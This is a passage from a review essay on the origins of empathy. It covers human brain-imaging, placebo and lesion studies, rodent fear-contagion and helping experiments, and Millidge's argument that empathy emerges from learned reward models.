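The team also trained separate patterns inside the parts of the insula and cingulate that responded to both kinds of pain. A pattern trained on one kind could not predict the other. But even patterns trained on the photographs distinguished severe from mild injuries with only 57% accuracy in the cingulate and 71% in the insula. If a region's activity contains so little detectable information about other people's pain, researchers would probably find no shared code there even if one existed.

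The instructions may have contributed too. Deliberately imagining an injury is mentalizing, which could help explain why mentalizing areas predicted the ratings. But the two patterns still responded differently, on average, in another experiment where the 15 participants simply watched.

These results are good evidence that looking at a crushed finger does not produce a milder form of the pain of having one's own finger crushed. They are weaker evidence against emotional contagion, which requires only that the observer feel a similar emotion. For example, a mother whose son has broken his arm can share his distress without feeling anything like pain in her own arm.

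### A fake painkiller

Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, changed people's pain by giving 49 of 102 participants a fake painkiller. They told those 49 that it would not affect anyone else's pain. Then they delivered electric shocks either to the participant or to another person in the room.

People who had taken the placebo said their own shocks hurt less. They also rated the other person's shocks as less painful and found them less unpleasant to watch. Activity in the left anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate was lower both when they received shocks and when they watched the other person receive them. In a second experiment, 50 people underwent the placebo procedure, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Naltrexone abolished the placebo's effect on their own pain and on their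 ratings of the other person's pain.

This is better evidence than an overlap in a scan, because changing one response changed the other. But the connection could be an inference rather than a shared feeling. A participant whose own shock barely hurt may conclude that the shocks are mild and worry less about the next person. Naltrexone would also undo that inference, by making her own shocks hurt again. Telling her that the other person had taken no painkiller would do little to correct the inference unless she realized how much the pill had dulled her own pain.

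The placebo could also have reduced unpleasant feelings in general. Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), in *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, found no reduction specific to bodily sensation when people looked at realistic pictures of pain. That result fits a general effect better than a shared sense of pain. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (2026) reports that naltrexone influences both people's own pain and their empathy for pain, but a drug that alters a person's own pain could also alter their estimate of someone else's.

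Even if adults do reuse some of their own pain circuits when they see others suffer, scans of adults can't show how those circuits became connected to the sight of suffering. Preston and de Waal would say that evolution connected them, and Heyes would say that experience did.

### What patients lose

Scans can show that a region is active but not that a person needs it. To find that out, researchers study people with brain damage. They look especially for a double dissociation, in which damage in one place impairs one ability and spares another, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. *Two systems for empathy* (Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry, 2009) reported one. The study tested 11 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Another eight had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, which is farther out to the side and includes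 the likely human counterpart of F5, the area where researchers first found mirror neurons in monkeys. The comparison groups were 11 patients with damage farther back in the brain and 34 healthy people.

All of them filled in a questionnaire about perspective-taking, concern and distress. They also looked at 52 photographs of eyes and chose which of two words described each expression. They then heard eight stories in which one person leaves a room and secretly watches another move an object. They had to work out what the second person thought the first person knew.

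The ventromedial patients did badly on the stories and on the perspective-taking part of the questionnaire. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues report that the inferior frontal patients instead had trouble recognizing expressions and had low emotional empathy. But the published averages do not show low emotional empathy in that group. On a scale from −14 to +14, the scores for concern and personal distress average about 3.2 in the inferior frontal patients, 2.8 in the healthy group, and −1.1 in the patients with damage farther back. The most likely explanation seems to be that someone accidentally switched the columns for the inferior frontal patients and those with damage farther back, since the numbers would then fit the conclusion.

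The study's labels also don't quite match its measures. Recognizing an expression is a form of mentalizing, and a questionnaire about tender feelings measures concern, or at least self-reported concern. The study didn't measure whether patients caught feelings from someone else. Most of the patients had head injuries, which can cause widespread damage that a scan misses. So the study supports the idea that empathy has separable parts, but it doesn't establish that emotional contagion is one of them.

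Evidence on the anterior insula is more relevant, though the groups are tiny. Mount Sinai's *Researchers Identify Area Of The Brain That Processes Empathy* describes 2012 work by Xiaosi Gu and colleagues, in which patients at a Beijing hospital looked at photographs of people in pain. Gu's team compared three patients who had lost part of the anterior insula in tumor surgery with nine patients who had damage elsewhere and 14 healthy people. The three had difficulty perceiving the pain, whether or not the task was about pain.

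Studies of strokes give similar but less consistent results. The review *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* includes a study by Leigh and colleagues of 27 people with strokes in the right hemisphere. Loss of affective empathy was associated with damage to the anterior insula and to the temporal pole, at the front tip of the temporal lobe. Every patient who had lost it also had trouble hearing emotion in people's voices, so some may have failed to share feelings because they didn't notice them. Another study in the review found affective empathy largely intact in 34 stroke patients. Most of those strokes were deep in the brain or in the brainstem, and none was listed as affecting the insula, so the two findings don't conflict much.

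Patients with insula damage also differ from one another. *Dynamical predictions of insular hubs for social cognition* cites some who could neither recognize disgust in others nor feel it normally, and another, with a stroke in the right insula, who could do both. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* describes someone who had lost much of the insula, the anterior cingulate and the amygdala on both sides and still suffered from pain. If a person can suffer after losing much of these areas, activity in them is weak evidence that an observer is sharing someone's suffering.

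The findings on the amygdala depend on which part of empathy researchers test. The review *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* reports that damage to both amygdalae can impair the sharing of feelings. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) mention their separate finding that patients with amygdala damage are no less willing than others to empathize. Both findings could be true, since a person can be willing to empathize but share little of what someone else feels.

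The 2026 study mainly measured willingness to empathize after ventromedial damage. Participants chose between two decks of cards 40 times, each time before seeing a photograph of a child refugee. With one deck, they had to concentrate on the child's feelings, and with the other, they had to describe the child's appearance. The 13 ventromedial patients chose the feeling deck 47% of the time, compared with 44% for patients with other damage and 37% for healthy people. These differences were not significant, but the patients showed no obvious sign of avoiding empathy.

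In an earlier experiment that Scheffer and colleagues describe, participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a game with money. Participants without damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex were more generous to partners they believed were suffering, but patients with this damage were not. Evidently, someone who is willing to think about another person's feelings may still not be willing to pay to relieve that person's suffering, and willingness to pay is closer to prosocial motivation.

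Damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex also affects decisions that have nothing to do with other people. Patients choose badly in gambling tasks and have trouble considering how full they are when deciding what to eat. This suggests the region helps people judge the value of things, including food and other people's welfare. It looks more like part of a general system for learning and using values than a dedicated mechanism for empathy.

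### Why a lesion cannot show that a circuit is innate

If damage to a region abolishes empathy, that doesn't prove the region contains an innate circuit for empathy. The damage may have removed something more general that empathy needs, such as the ability to hear sadness in a voice. Empathy seems easy to disrupt. *Loss of empathy in stroke* cites a study in which 56% of patients with brain lesions scored more than two standard deviations below average on empathy tests. Under a normal distribution, only about 2% of healthy people would score that low.

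Even if the region handles nothing except empathy, it may have become specialized through learning, as the visual word form area does. In 1892 the French neurologist Jules Dejerine described a man who, after a stroke, could still speak and write but could not read, even what he had written himself. Neurologists now associate this condition, pure alexia, with damage to the word area or its connections. A small lesion had removed one learned skill and left closely related skills intact, which is the kind of evidence that makes a capacity look like a built-in module.

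A nativist can fairly reply that empathy is much older than reading, so evolution has had time to build a circuit for it. But this argument rests on evolutionary history, and the lesion doesn't support it. Even if the damage had the same effect in every patient, that wouldn't show that the circuit is innate, because the word area is in much the same place in every reader, though reading is learned.

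Cortical lesions are also a poor test of Byrnes's position, because he expects the cortex to be full of learned material and places the innate part deeper, in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Damage there is hard to study because it often kills people or leaves them too ill to test.

### Three cases that say more about origin

Brain damage in infancy, lifelong inability to feel pain, and psychopathy are more informative because each involves a difference that has been present since early in life. The table lists the predictions of the four positions. Most of these predictions are inferred from the theories rather than stated by their defenders.

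| Position | Prefrontal damage in infancy | Never having felt pain | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception-action model (Preston and de Waal) | Contagion survives, but understanding and self-control suffer | A weak response to others' pain, because the observer has no pain of her own to activate | A weak or inhibited link between perceiving and feeling |
| Learned Matching (Heyes) | Contagion survives, but controlled appraisal suffers | No learned link from a wince to pain, but normal links for fear and sadness | Weak emotions, or too little matching experience |
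| Generalization of a learned reward model (Millidge) | Little concern for others and poor learning about one's own rewards | Little concern about injuries, but normal concern about hunger or grief | Poor learning about rewards and punishments of all kinds |
| Innate drive that reads learned feelings (Byrnes) | Little concern, if the lost cortex would have supplied what the drive reads | Normal concern, provided the person knows that others feel bad | A weak drive, possibly with normal learning about one's own rewards |

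#### Damage in infancy

In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults with prefrontal damage from infancy. A vehicle had run over one of them at 15 months, and surgeons had removed a tumor from the other's frontal lobe at three months. Both had normal intelligence and had grown up in stable homes with siblings who did well. But they lied and stole, showed little remorse, and neglected their own children. They also reasoned poorly about moral problems, whereas people who suffer similar damage as adults usually still know the rules they break.

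In 2014 Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues reported a similar contrast. People with ventromedial damage from childhood or adolescence were more likely than others to approve of harming someone for their own benefit, while people whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such actions about as often as anyone else.

Losing the ventromedial cortex in infancy impairs caring more than losing it in adulthood. This fits better with the idea that the region helps people learn to care, and that much of what they learn is stored elsewhere in the brain, than with the idea that it contains a finished circuit for caring. Anderson's two patients were also bad at learning to avoid losing choices in a gambling task, as Millidge's theory would predict.

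But an innate drive would need learning too. A child born with a drive that makes other people's happiness rewarding might still never come to care about anyone if she lost the cortex that would have learned from those rewards. So early damage is good evidence that mature concern requires learning, but poor evidence about whether the reward that guides the learning is social.

#### People who have never felt pain

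A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain and can burn a hand without it hurting. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that these patients judged pain from facial expressions about as well as other people did, but tended to underestimate it in videos of injuries where the victim's face and voice showed no sign of pain.

In a follow-up brain-scan study, seeing other people's pain activated the insula and the middle of the cingulate in the patients too (Jarrett, 2009, *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain*). *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in physicians, reports that patients who scored higher on a test of affective empathy had stronger responses in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate.

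The patients had never felt pain, so their brain activity could not have come from reusing their own pain. The same activity in other people therefore need not come from reused pain. Krishnan and colleagues make the related point that parts of the cingulate supposedly encoding pain can become active in people who cannot feel it.

The videos are more useful for working out where empathy comes from. Someone who has never been hurt by a cut has no bad experience of cuts to carry over to another person, so both Millidge and Heyes would expect the sight of a cut alone to mean less to her. An innate tendency to feel distress at the sight of a distressed face would explain why she does better with faces. But she has also been frightened and sad, and has seen other people in those states, so she could have learned what a miserable face means without ever having felt pain.

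Judging how much something hurts is also mentalizing, and it reveals little about whether the patients care. A better test would measure how much they would give up to spare a stranger a burn. If they gave up as much as other people do, spillover from their own experience of pain could not explain it, though spillover from other kinds of misery still might.

#### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy are callous and feel little remorse, but many understand other people well enough to manipulate them. The review of violent crime classes psychopathy as a problem with sharing other people's feelings, not with understanding them, and autism as roughly the reverse. If someone knows he is causing pain and isn't bothered, the obvious explanation is that he lacks a drive other people have.

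In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, Millidge argues that the capable, calculating psychopath who lacks only empathy is mostly a cultural stereotype. Real psychopaths tend to have blunted emotions, poor self-control and a taste for dangerous risks, and they learn badly from reinforcement, especially punishment. Researchers have also found abnormalities in their amygdala and reward system. Millidge concludes that psychopaths have poor learned reward models, and that their lack of empathy is one of several consequences.

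Poor learning from punishment supports his view, because a missing social drive would not by itself make someone bad at avoiding their own losses. But it doesn't rule out a missing drive, since a single abnormality early in development could weaken both the drive and the learning. This is plausible because the amygdala is involved in many different processes. Blunted emotion also makes the evidence harder to interpret, since someone who feels little distress has little to share, whatever connects their feelings to other people's.

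Scheffer and colleagues cite research in which psychopathic offenders did not empathize spontaneously but did so when researchers encouraged them to. This is evidence against a complete inability to share feelings, but it is consistent with a weak tendency to pay attention to other people's feelings. That tendency could be weak because the offenders have little drive to pay attention, or because they have learned that doing so brings no reward.

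The most useful people to study would be callous adults who learn normally from their own gains and losses. Millidge's explanation implies they should be rare. If they are common, poor value learning cannot be the usual reason for callousness, and a missing social drive becomes much more likely.

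## Shared distress and helping in rats and mice

Researchers can control the experience and brain activity of rats and mice in ways they cannot with children. They can decide which companions an animal grows up with and whether it has ever received a shock, and they can silence or activate chosen cells during an encounter. Controlling experience helps show whether a response is innate or learned. Silencing or activating cells shows what the cells do but, like evidence from brain damage, cannot show whether that role is innate.

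### Cells that respond to another rat's pain

In the standard experiment, one rat receives electric shocks through the floor of its cage while another watches through a transparent divider. The watching rat often freezes, as rats do when they sense danger and cannot escape. Carrillo and colleagues used this setup to look for mirror-like cells in the anterior cingulate cortex of 17 rats. In other sessions, they applied a painful heat laser to the same rats' paws or tails to measure the response to a rat's own pain, and played a tone the rats had learned to associate with shocks to measure the response to fear without pain.

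The team followed 84 cells in 13 of the rats through all the sessions. Fifty-nine responded more when another rat received a strong shock than when the shock went to an empty grid beside it. Of those 59, 28 (47%) also responded to the rat's own pain and 14 to the frightening tone, but only three to both. If the cells had simply signaled that something alarming was happening, more of them should have responded to both. The comparison is imperfect because a burn is more immediate than a warning tone, and because the rats heard the tone a day later, when the electrodes might have lost some cells.

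Even a cell that responds to both kinds of pain might represent them differently, for example by firing hardest for a strong shock to another rat but a mild burn to its own paw. To test for a shared code, the team trained a statistical model to estimate the intensity of another rat's shock from the activity of 69 cells. They then applied the model, without retraining it, to the laser sessions. Its estimates correlated with the laser's actual intensity at r = 0.66. A model trained on the rat's own pain could not estimate the other rat's shocks (r = 0.13), but r rose to 0.60 when the team used only the 11 suitable cells that responded to both kinds of pain.

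Some cells encode a rat's own pain and another rat's pain in the same way, while many cells that closely track its own pain do not respond to another's. A brain scanner would blend the signals from both groups, which may be one reason the patterns for a person's own pain in human scans did not carry over to someone else's. Squeaking can't explain the overlap, because the shocks made rats squeak but the laser did not.

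In new groups of rats, the team injected the cingulate with either muscimol, a drug that quiets neurons, or salt water. The six rats that received muscimol froze much less than the other eight while watching another rat get shocked, but froze just as much in response to the tone. The region therefore helps rats react to another rat's distress but is not needed for freezing in general. However, the drug quieted every cell in the area, so the effect may not come from the mirror-like cells.

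Keysers and Gazzola (2023), in *Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents*, give good reasons to doubt that a rat freezing beside a frozen rat is copying a posture without sharing a feeling, a possibility that *Bidirectional cingulate-dependent danger information transfer across rats* leaves open. The two animals don't freeze at the same moments, and observers don't copy the jumping that shocks provoke. Observers that have somewhere to hide go there instead of freezing, which makes sense if they have caught fear but not if they are imitating. Keysers and Gazzola don't claim to know whether the fear feels like anything to a rat, which is a separate question.

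### What a rat has to learn first

Carrillo's team had shocked every observer two or three weeks before the recordings because of an experiment by Atsak, Orre and colleagues (2011), *Experience Modulates Vicarious Freezing in Rats*. In that experiment, about half of the observers, all of them female, received four shocks in one chamber and a reminder shock there the next day. The observers later watched a cagemate receive five shocks in a different chamber, with different walls, lighting and smells. Observers that had been shocked themselves froze, while the others showed no significant increase in freezing.

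The shocked rats froze more than inexperienced rats when Atsak's team played them a full recording of a shock session, including the squeaks, but not when they heard artificial sounds. They also did not freeze in the same way when their cagemate stood on a plastic floor that blocked the current. These results suggest that past shocks had not simply made the rats nervous about everything.

The recording contained ultrasonic alarm calls, which would be an obvious cue for an innate mechanism. But when played alone, the calls caused no more freezing than artificial sounds, even in rats that had received shocks. Keysers and Gazzola cite another experiment in which such calls did make rats freeze, so the evidence is mixed.

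Atsak and Carrillo both favor an explanation very close to what Heyes calls self-stimulation. A rat that receives a shock hears itself squeak and jump while it is in pain. If those sounds become linked to pain, another rat's squeaks can later bring back some of that pain. Carrillo's team predicted from this that experience with the laser would not prepare a rat to respond to another's shocks, because the laser hurts without causing squeaks.

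Rats' response to silence is a better test than their response to squeaking. A rat stops rustling when it freezes, and Keysers and Gazzola report that stopping a recording of a rat's movements is enough to make another rat freeze. In 2020 Andreia Cruz and colleagues used behavioral tests and optogenetics, a technique for controlling cells with light, to find out how silence comes to have this effect. They concluded that a rat learns the response because its own freezing goes together with shock. This is some of the best evidence for Heyes's theory in any species, because the rats acquired a response they had previously lacked, while the finger-training experiments and the conditioning of adults altered links that people already had. The rat may still treat the silence only as a useful warning and learn nothing from it about another rat's feelings.

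In 2010, Daejong Jeon and colleagues reported that mice that had never received a shock froze while watching other mice being shocked, and froze more when the other mouse was a sibling or mate. Sehoon Keum and colleagues found in 2018 that one strain's unusually strong response came from a variant of a single gene, *Nrxn3*, and that the effect was specific to fear acquired by watching. This finding is much more informative than a twin study of empathy questionnaires because it separates the social response from general fearfulness. But the gene may only control how strongly the cingulate responds to a cue, in which case the finding doesn't show whether the animal had to learn what the cue meant.

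The results for rats and mice conflict less than they appear to. Jeon's mice saw 20 shocks in four minutes, while Atsak's rats saw five over more than ten minutes, and Atsak's team suggested that more intense or frequent shocks might also have affected rats with no experience of shock. Species and sex may matter too. Experience with shock matters in at least some mouse experiments. In *Empathic Fear Responses in Mice*, animals that had received shocks froze when others did, whether the others were cagemates or strangers, and as soon as 30 minutes after their own shocks.

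Moreover, an animal that has never received a shock has still felt pain. Atsak's rats had flown in from the United States, and unfamiliar people had picked them up. Mice nip one another and squeak. Heyes could therefore say that the mice had already learned a weak link, which a strong enough stimulus could activate. All of these results also fit the nativist explanation that mice are born with a weak link, which shocks strengthen.

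An experiment could separate innate preparation from general learning by pairing young mice's own shocks with either recorded squeaks or an artificial sound that is equally loud and unpleasant. If the mice learned to fear the squeaks faster, evolution would probably have prepared them to do so. If they learned to fear both sounds equally fast, general learning would seem sufficient to explain the fear.

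Shock experience is not always enough to produce contagion, either. In *Rat behavior and dopamine release are modulated by conspecific distress*, rats that sometimes received shocks froze no more during a companion's shock than on neutral trials. A light indicated in advance which rat would be shocked, so a companion's shock also meant the observer was safe. Learned Matching predicts weak contagion in that situation.

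Most of this research is about fear and pain, but rats seem to catch playfulness too. Kaufmann, Brecht and Ishiyama (2022), in *Tickle contagion in the rat somatosensory cortex*, tickled rats and then let them watch another rat being tickled. The watchers made the high-pitched calls that rats make when they play, and many of the touch-sensitive brain cells that had responded to their own tickling responded again. But some of those cells also responded when the experimenter tickled the air, so the rats may have been expecting their own turn. The team proposes testing rats that have never been tickled.

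### What catching fear is good for

Preston and de Waal trace emotional contagion to parental care. Keysers and Gazzola think it more likely evolved for self-protection, because a rat that catches fear from its neighbor can prepare for a threat before meeting it. Watchers often respond by hiding, which does not help the animal in distress. Rats also catch fear from unfamiliar rats, and many species flee at the alarm calls of other species, which they have no reason to care for. Contagion also conveys some information about the danger. When the distressed animal was shocked elsewhere and the threat is no longer close, both animals look around and rear up on their hind legs instead of freezing.

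This is a plausible account of why contagion is useful. Keysers and Gazzola go further and argue that, since rats, mice and people use similar brain areas for contagion, there must have been a strong evolutionary reason to preserve it for about 100 million years. That doesn't follow, because evolution may have preserved a cingulate cortex that processes pain and learns what predicts it. Animals with the same cortex and similar experiences would then develop similar responses to others' pain, even if selection had never favored the similarity.

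### Watching a fight

The best candidate for an unlearned mirror response in rodents is a response to aggression. *Scientists discover mirror neurons in mice and find they're tuned to aggression* (Bai, 2023) describes research at Stanford by Taehong Yang, Nirao Shah and colleagues. They recorded from a part of the hypothalamus that drives attacks in male mice, and found that nearly the same cells were active when a mouse fought and when it watched a fight through a transparent divider. Although the rival's smell triggers the cells in a fighting mouse, the response in a watching mouse depends on sight. The watcher's cells fired only while it was facing the fight, and not at all in the dark. The cells did not respond when other mice sniffed, groomed or ran on a wheel.

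When Yang's team silenced the cells, males made about a third as many attacks and threats as usual. When the team activated them, males attacked three times as often, and they also attacked females and threatened their own reflections. So these cells help cause aggression as well as respond to the sight of it. No one has shown this causal role for most mirror neurons in monkeys.

According to Bai, the cells responded even in mice that had never fought or seen a fight. If so, the associative account has trouble explaining the result, because these mice had never had a chance to connect the sight of fighting with doing it. Most laboratory mice grow up with littermates, though, and may have learned some of that connection by shoving each other. But shoving in a nest would do little to prepare a mouse to recognize two adult males attacking each other behind a screen, so the result still favors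 an innate response.

Another group has since confirmed part of the Stanford finding. *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state* (2024) reports recordings from hypothalamic cells in mice that first fought and then watched fights. The researchers could identify moments of both watching and attacking from one component of the cells' activity during watching. But every mouse had fought before it watched, so the claim that the cells respond without prior experience of fighting still depends on the Stanford work.

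It is also unclear what a mouse gains from watching a fight. Shah's group did not study how watching affected the mice. *Aggression experience and observation promote shared behavioral and neural changes*, a December 2024 preprint, reports that watching evokes activity much like that of fighting in brain networks that generate behavior, but that signals related to reward and threat differ in important ways. Watchers and fighters later used similar defensive strategies in a harder encounter. A mouse may therefore learn from watching a fight without feeling what either fighter feels.

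Experience and company also influence what these circuits do. In earlier work on the hypothalamic cells, Yang and colleagues described the aggression these cells drive as developmentally hard-wired. Activating the cells made solitary males aggressive. It did not have this effect on socially housed males that had entered another male's territory, unless the intruders could no longer sense pheromones. In *Familiarity Gates Socially Transmitted Aggression via the Medial Amygdala* (2025), seeing a familiar mouse attack activated the medial amygdala, which processes social smells, and made the watcher more aggressive later. Neuroscience News reports that this happened only in males, and only when they knew the attacker. In *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight*, Careaga quotes the neuroscientist Nancy Padilla-Coreano, who considered it an open question whether females have mirror-like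 cells for aggression.

The finding suggests that the hypothalamus, where Byrnes expects to find innate social drives, can respond to events that involve only other animals. If the watcher shares either animal's state, it is the attacker's, so this is not empathy for the victim.

### Grooming the distressed and reviving the unconscious

Mice and rats also approach and groom distressed companions. When only one of two companions is distressed, they approach that one, so they can evidently tell who is in distress, an ability that emotional contagion alone does not require. Keysers and Gazzola cite several studies in which the company and grooming calmed the recipient.

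In 2021 Ye Emily Wu and colleagues identified part of the circuit that leads mice to groom stressed partners. Mice groomed a partner more after it had been through any of several kinds of stress, and the smell of a stressed mouse was enough to trigger the grooming. Cells in the medial amygdala responded differently to stressed and unstressed partners. Wu's team activated and silenced cells there and found that a group marked by the signaling molecule tachykinin promoted grooming through its connections to the medial preoptic area. This region, at the front of the hypothalamus, is also important for parental behavior.

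Two papers published in *Science* in 2025 describe how mice respond to an unresponsive partner. Wenjian Sun and colleagues placed mice with a partner that was under anesthesia or dead. The mice sniffed and groomed it, then bit its mouth and pulled on its tongue. They did this more to familiar partners, started only after the partner had been motionless for some time, and stopped once it began to move. These actions opened the partner's airway and helped anesthetized partners wake up sooner. Oxytocin cells in the hypothalamus responded differently to unconscious and active partners, and mice needed both these cells and oxytocin signaling to perform the reviving actions. Fangmiao Sun, Wu and Weizhe Hong found that the medial amygdala also has a causal role. Its activity and the mice's behavior both differed depending on whether the partner was unresponsive or merely stressed.

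A young laboratory mouse is unlikely to have learned to pull the tongue of an unconscious companion, because it would seldom if ever have met one or had a chance to discover what worked. That makes the action a much better candidate for an innate behavior than freezing at a squeak. The motive is less clear. A mouse might lick and bite an oddly still companion because the stillness disturbs it or because it wants a response, and the companion would recover faster in either case. Evolution could favor such behavior for its effect on survival without giving the mouse any wish for the other to live.

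Comforting touch could have a larger learned component. Nearly every mouse has had a mother that licked it and littermates whose contact kept it warm. Locating the cells that drive grooming doesn't show whether grooming requires this early experience. A good test would be to raise mice with as little maternal licking as they can tolerate and see whether the same amygdala cells still respond to the smell of stress.

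### Whom a rat will free

The best-known helping experiments involve a rat in a narrow plastic tube with a door that opens only from the outside. In 2011 Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues found that most free rats learned, over days, to open the door for a trapped cagemate, while few opened an empty tube. Their 2014 follow-up, *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience*, tested whether genes or experience determine whom a rat will help.

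The researchers used two strains that look different, one white and the other with black patches. Rats freed strangers of their own strain as readily as cagemates, but did not free strangers of the other strain. After living with a single rat of the other strain, they also freed strangers of that strain.

In the decisive test, the team had mothers of one strain raise pups of the other from birth, and made sure that these pups never met their own strain. As adults, the fostered rats freed strangers of the strain that had raised them, but not rats of their own strain, to whom they were more closely related. A rat therefore has to learn what its group looks or smells like, and has no innate template of its own strain to guide whom it helps.

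Rats, much like people, can share another's distress without acting on it. Keysers and Gazzola note that rats catch fear even from rats of strains they would not free. They suggest a plausible evolutionary reason. Any animal's fear is useful information, but help that takes effort or carries risk benefits the helper's genes only if the recipient is a relative or is likely to return the favor. In a later study by Ben-Ami Bartal's group, the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was more active in rats that freed a member of their own strain than in rats that left one of another strain trapped.

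Rats will also help each other get food. In 2015 Cristina Márquez and colleagues put pairs of rats in adjoining mazes. One rat chose between a side that gave food only to itself and a side that fed both animals, and it lost no food by feeding its partner. Choosers favored the side that fed both, but only if the partner could show that it wanted to go there. The chooser was apparently responding to its partner's behavior, and it is unclear whether the chooser understood that its partner was hungry.

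### Other reasons to open the door

A rat that frees a trapped rat might want company. In 2011 Ben-Ami Bartal's team found that rats kept opening the tube's door when it released the trapped rat into a separate space, but these rats had already learned that opening it brought them a companion. In 2014 Alan Silberberg and colleagues repeated the experiment with the rats kept apart from the start. The free rats did not get faster at opening the door until doing so led to contact.

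A liking for company cannot fully explain why rats help each other. In 2020, Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel found that rats learned to pull a chain that released another rat from a pool of water into a dry compartment, even though the two could not interact there. A liking for company also doesn't explain why some rats give up food, or work harder for it, to avoid shocking another rat. Keysers and Gazzola cite this finding and add that silencing the cingulate or the amygdala weakens the preference for not shocking the other rat.

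The rats may just want an unpleasant noise to stop. In 1962, George Rice and Priscilla Gainer reported "altruism" in rats that pressed a bar to lower a squealing, suspended companion to the floor. The following year, J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley found that rats pressed a bar even more to turn off white noise than to turn off recorded squeals. Noise remains a serious explanation wherever the victim squeals, but it explains opening the tube less convincingly, since trapped rats are often quiet and rats of an unfamiliar strain should be just as irritating as familiar ones.

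The helper may instead want to end its own distress. In 2016 Ben-Ami Bartal's group gave rats midazolam, a drug that reduces anxiety, and found that they stopped freeing trapped companions but still opened a tube for chocolate. This is good evidence that distress contributes to helping, but we would expect the same result whether a rat cares about its companion or only wants to feel better. Keysers and Gazzola conclude that it is too early to credit rodents with concern for others, and the experiments so far support this conclusion.

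The value a rat learns to place on its own rewards might spill over to the rewards of others and so supply the missing motive. Keysers and Gazzola describe a study in which rats released dopamine, a chemical that helps signal reward prediction errors, when they saw another rat receive a reward. The release resembled the response to a reward of their own, as one would expect if value spilled over. But it was significant only on the first trial, as one would also expect if the observer learned that it would get no food.

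### Innate actions, learned companions

The evidence supports different answers for different parts of what rodents do.

| Response | What looks innate | What looks learned | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing at another's distress | Freezing, and perhaps a weak response to distress in mice | That squeaks or sudden silence mean danger | Animals that have never received a shock have still been in pain |
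| Mirroring aggression | Some hypothalamic cells' response to the sight of a fight | Which attackers make a watcher more aggressive | Only one group has reported the response in inexperienced mice |
| Grooming and reviving | The actions, and a readiness to direct them at animals in trouble | Stronger reviving efforts for familiar partners | Early contact with mothers and littermates may be necessary |
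| Freeing a trapped rat | A drive to approach and make contact | How to open the door, and which strain to free | The rat may want company or relief |

Rats could have evolved a specific way of learning whom to help. In nature, the animals in a young rat's nest are usually its relatives, so genes that made rats help whatever kind of animal they grew up with would mostly benefit kin. The rats in the fostering experiment would then have been following an innate rule that normally works, and helped a strain other than their own because the experimenters had switched the nests. General learning offers a simpler explanation, which is that the rats' early companions provided warmth, play and safety, so similar animals became rewarding to be near.

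These explanations make different predictions about a rat raised beside another strain that it can see, hear and smell through a screen but never touch or gain anything from. If the rat later frees strangers of that strain, familiarity alone is enough to prompt helping, which would point to a special rule for recognizing one's group. If it leaves them in the tube, rats that have lived with another strain probably help its members because their companions rewarded them.

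## The argument that empathy comes free with a learned reward model

A rat may help the strain it grew up with because those companions once rewarded it. Beren Millidge thinks concern for others can start from even less. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, published in February 2023, he argues that an animal with purely selfish rewards will still come to value what happens to others, because its learned sense of what is good and bad generalizes too widely. His argument has four premises:

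1. The brain's model of the world represents one's own experiences and other people's similar experiences in overlapping ways.
2. The learned reward model has to put a value on any situation that might arise, although the animal has met reward in only a few.
3. It therefore gives other people's experiences some of the value of one's own.
4. That value lasts long enough, and is strong enough, to motivate action.

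### From a shared code to a shared value

In Millidge's account, much of the cortex starts out close to random and learns by predicting its sensory input. It can use one concept of pain for everyone, as it can with grasping, because separate concepts for self and other would take at least twice the storage and data. Millidge predicted that artificial learners trained among other agents would also develop mirror neurons. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) reports that simple artificial neural networks can form shared representations of self and other. Such overlap evidently does not require a biological brain, but this result does not establish how much overlap is typical.

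In an earlier essay, *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), Millidge argued that a learned reward model is needed, using the example of a machine that wants paperclips. If its reward depends on what it sees, it will keep staring at the paperclips it has and never look away, even to make more. If its reward depends on its own estimate of how many paperclips exist, its designers must know in advance how it will represent them, and their formula stops working when the machine revises its concepts. Evolution has a similar problem. Genes can make a burn hurt, but they cannot specify every way of getting burned, so the animal has to generalize from the burns it has had.

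Such generalizations are often wrong. Millidge notes that an artificial agent which does badly early in training may learn that everything is bad and then ignore actions that would have helped.

Spillover is a similar mistake, and Millidge thinks it happens in two brain systems. In the dopamine system, which learns what is worth pursuing, it produces prosocial motivation. A separate system centered on the amygdala learns which situations come before pain or a flinch and prepares the body. When that system detects signs of pain in someone else's injury, it prepares the observer's body, which is how he explains emotional contagion. Mentalizing doesn't need spillover, because a good model of the world will include other people's minds.

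### Similar others, bigger brains and other animals

If Millidge is right, people should empathize most with those whose experiences they represent most similarly to their own. He cites findings that people empathize more with members of their own group, and more with closely related species than with distant ones. But the rival theories also predict stronger empathy between similar individuals.

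The fostered rats are a harder test, because they freed strangers of the strain that had raised them but not strangers of the strain they resembled. Millidge could reply that a rat forms its concept of itself partly from the animals around it. Without an addition like this, the prediction about similarity is wrong in this case.

He also suggests that larger and more powerful models may have more empathy, because they learn more general concepts. But he adds that they may make finer distinctions, which would reduce spillover. Unless the theory specifies which effect is larger, no result can count against it.

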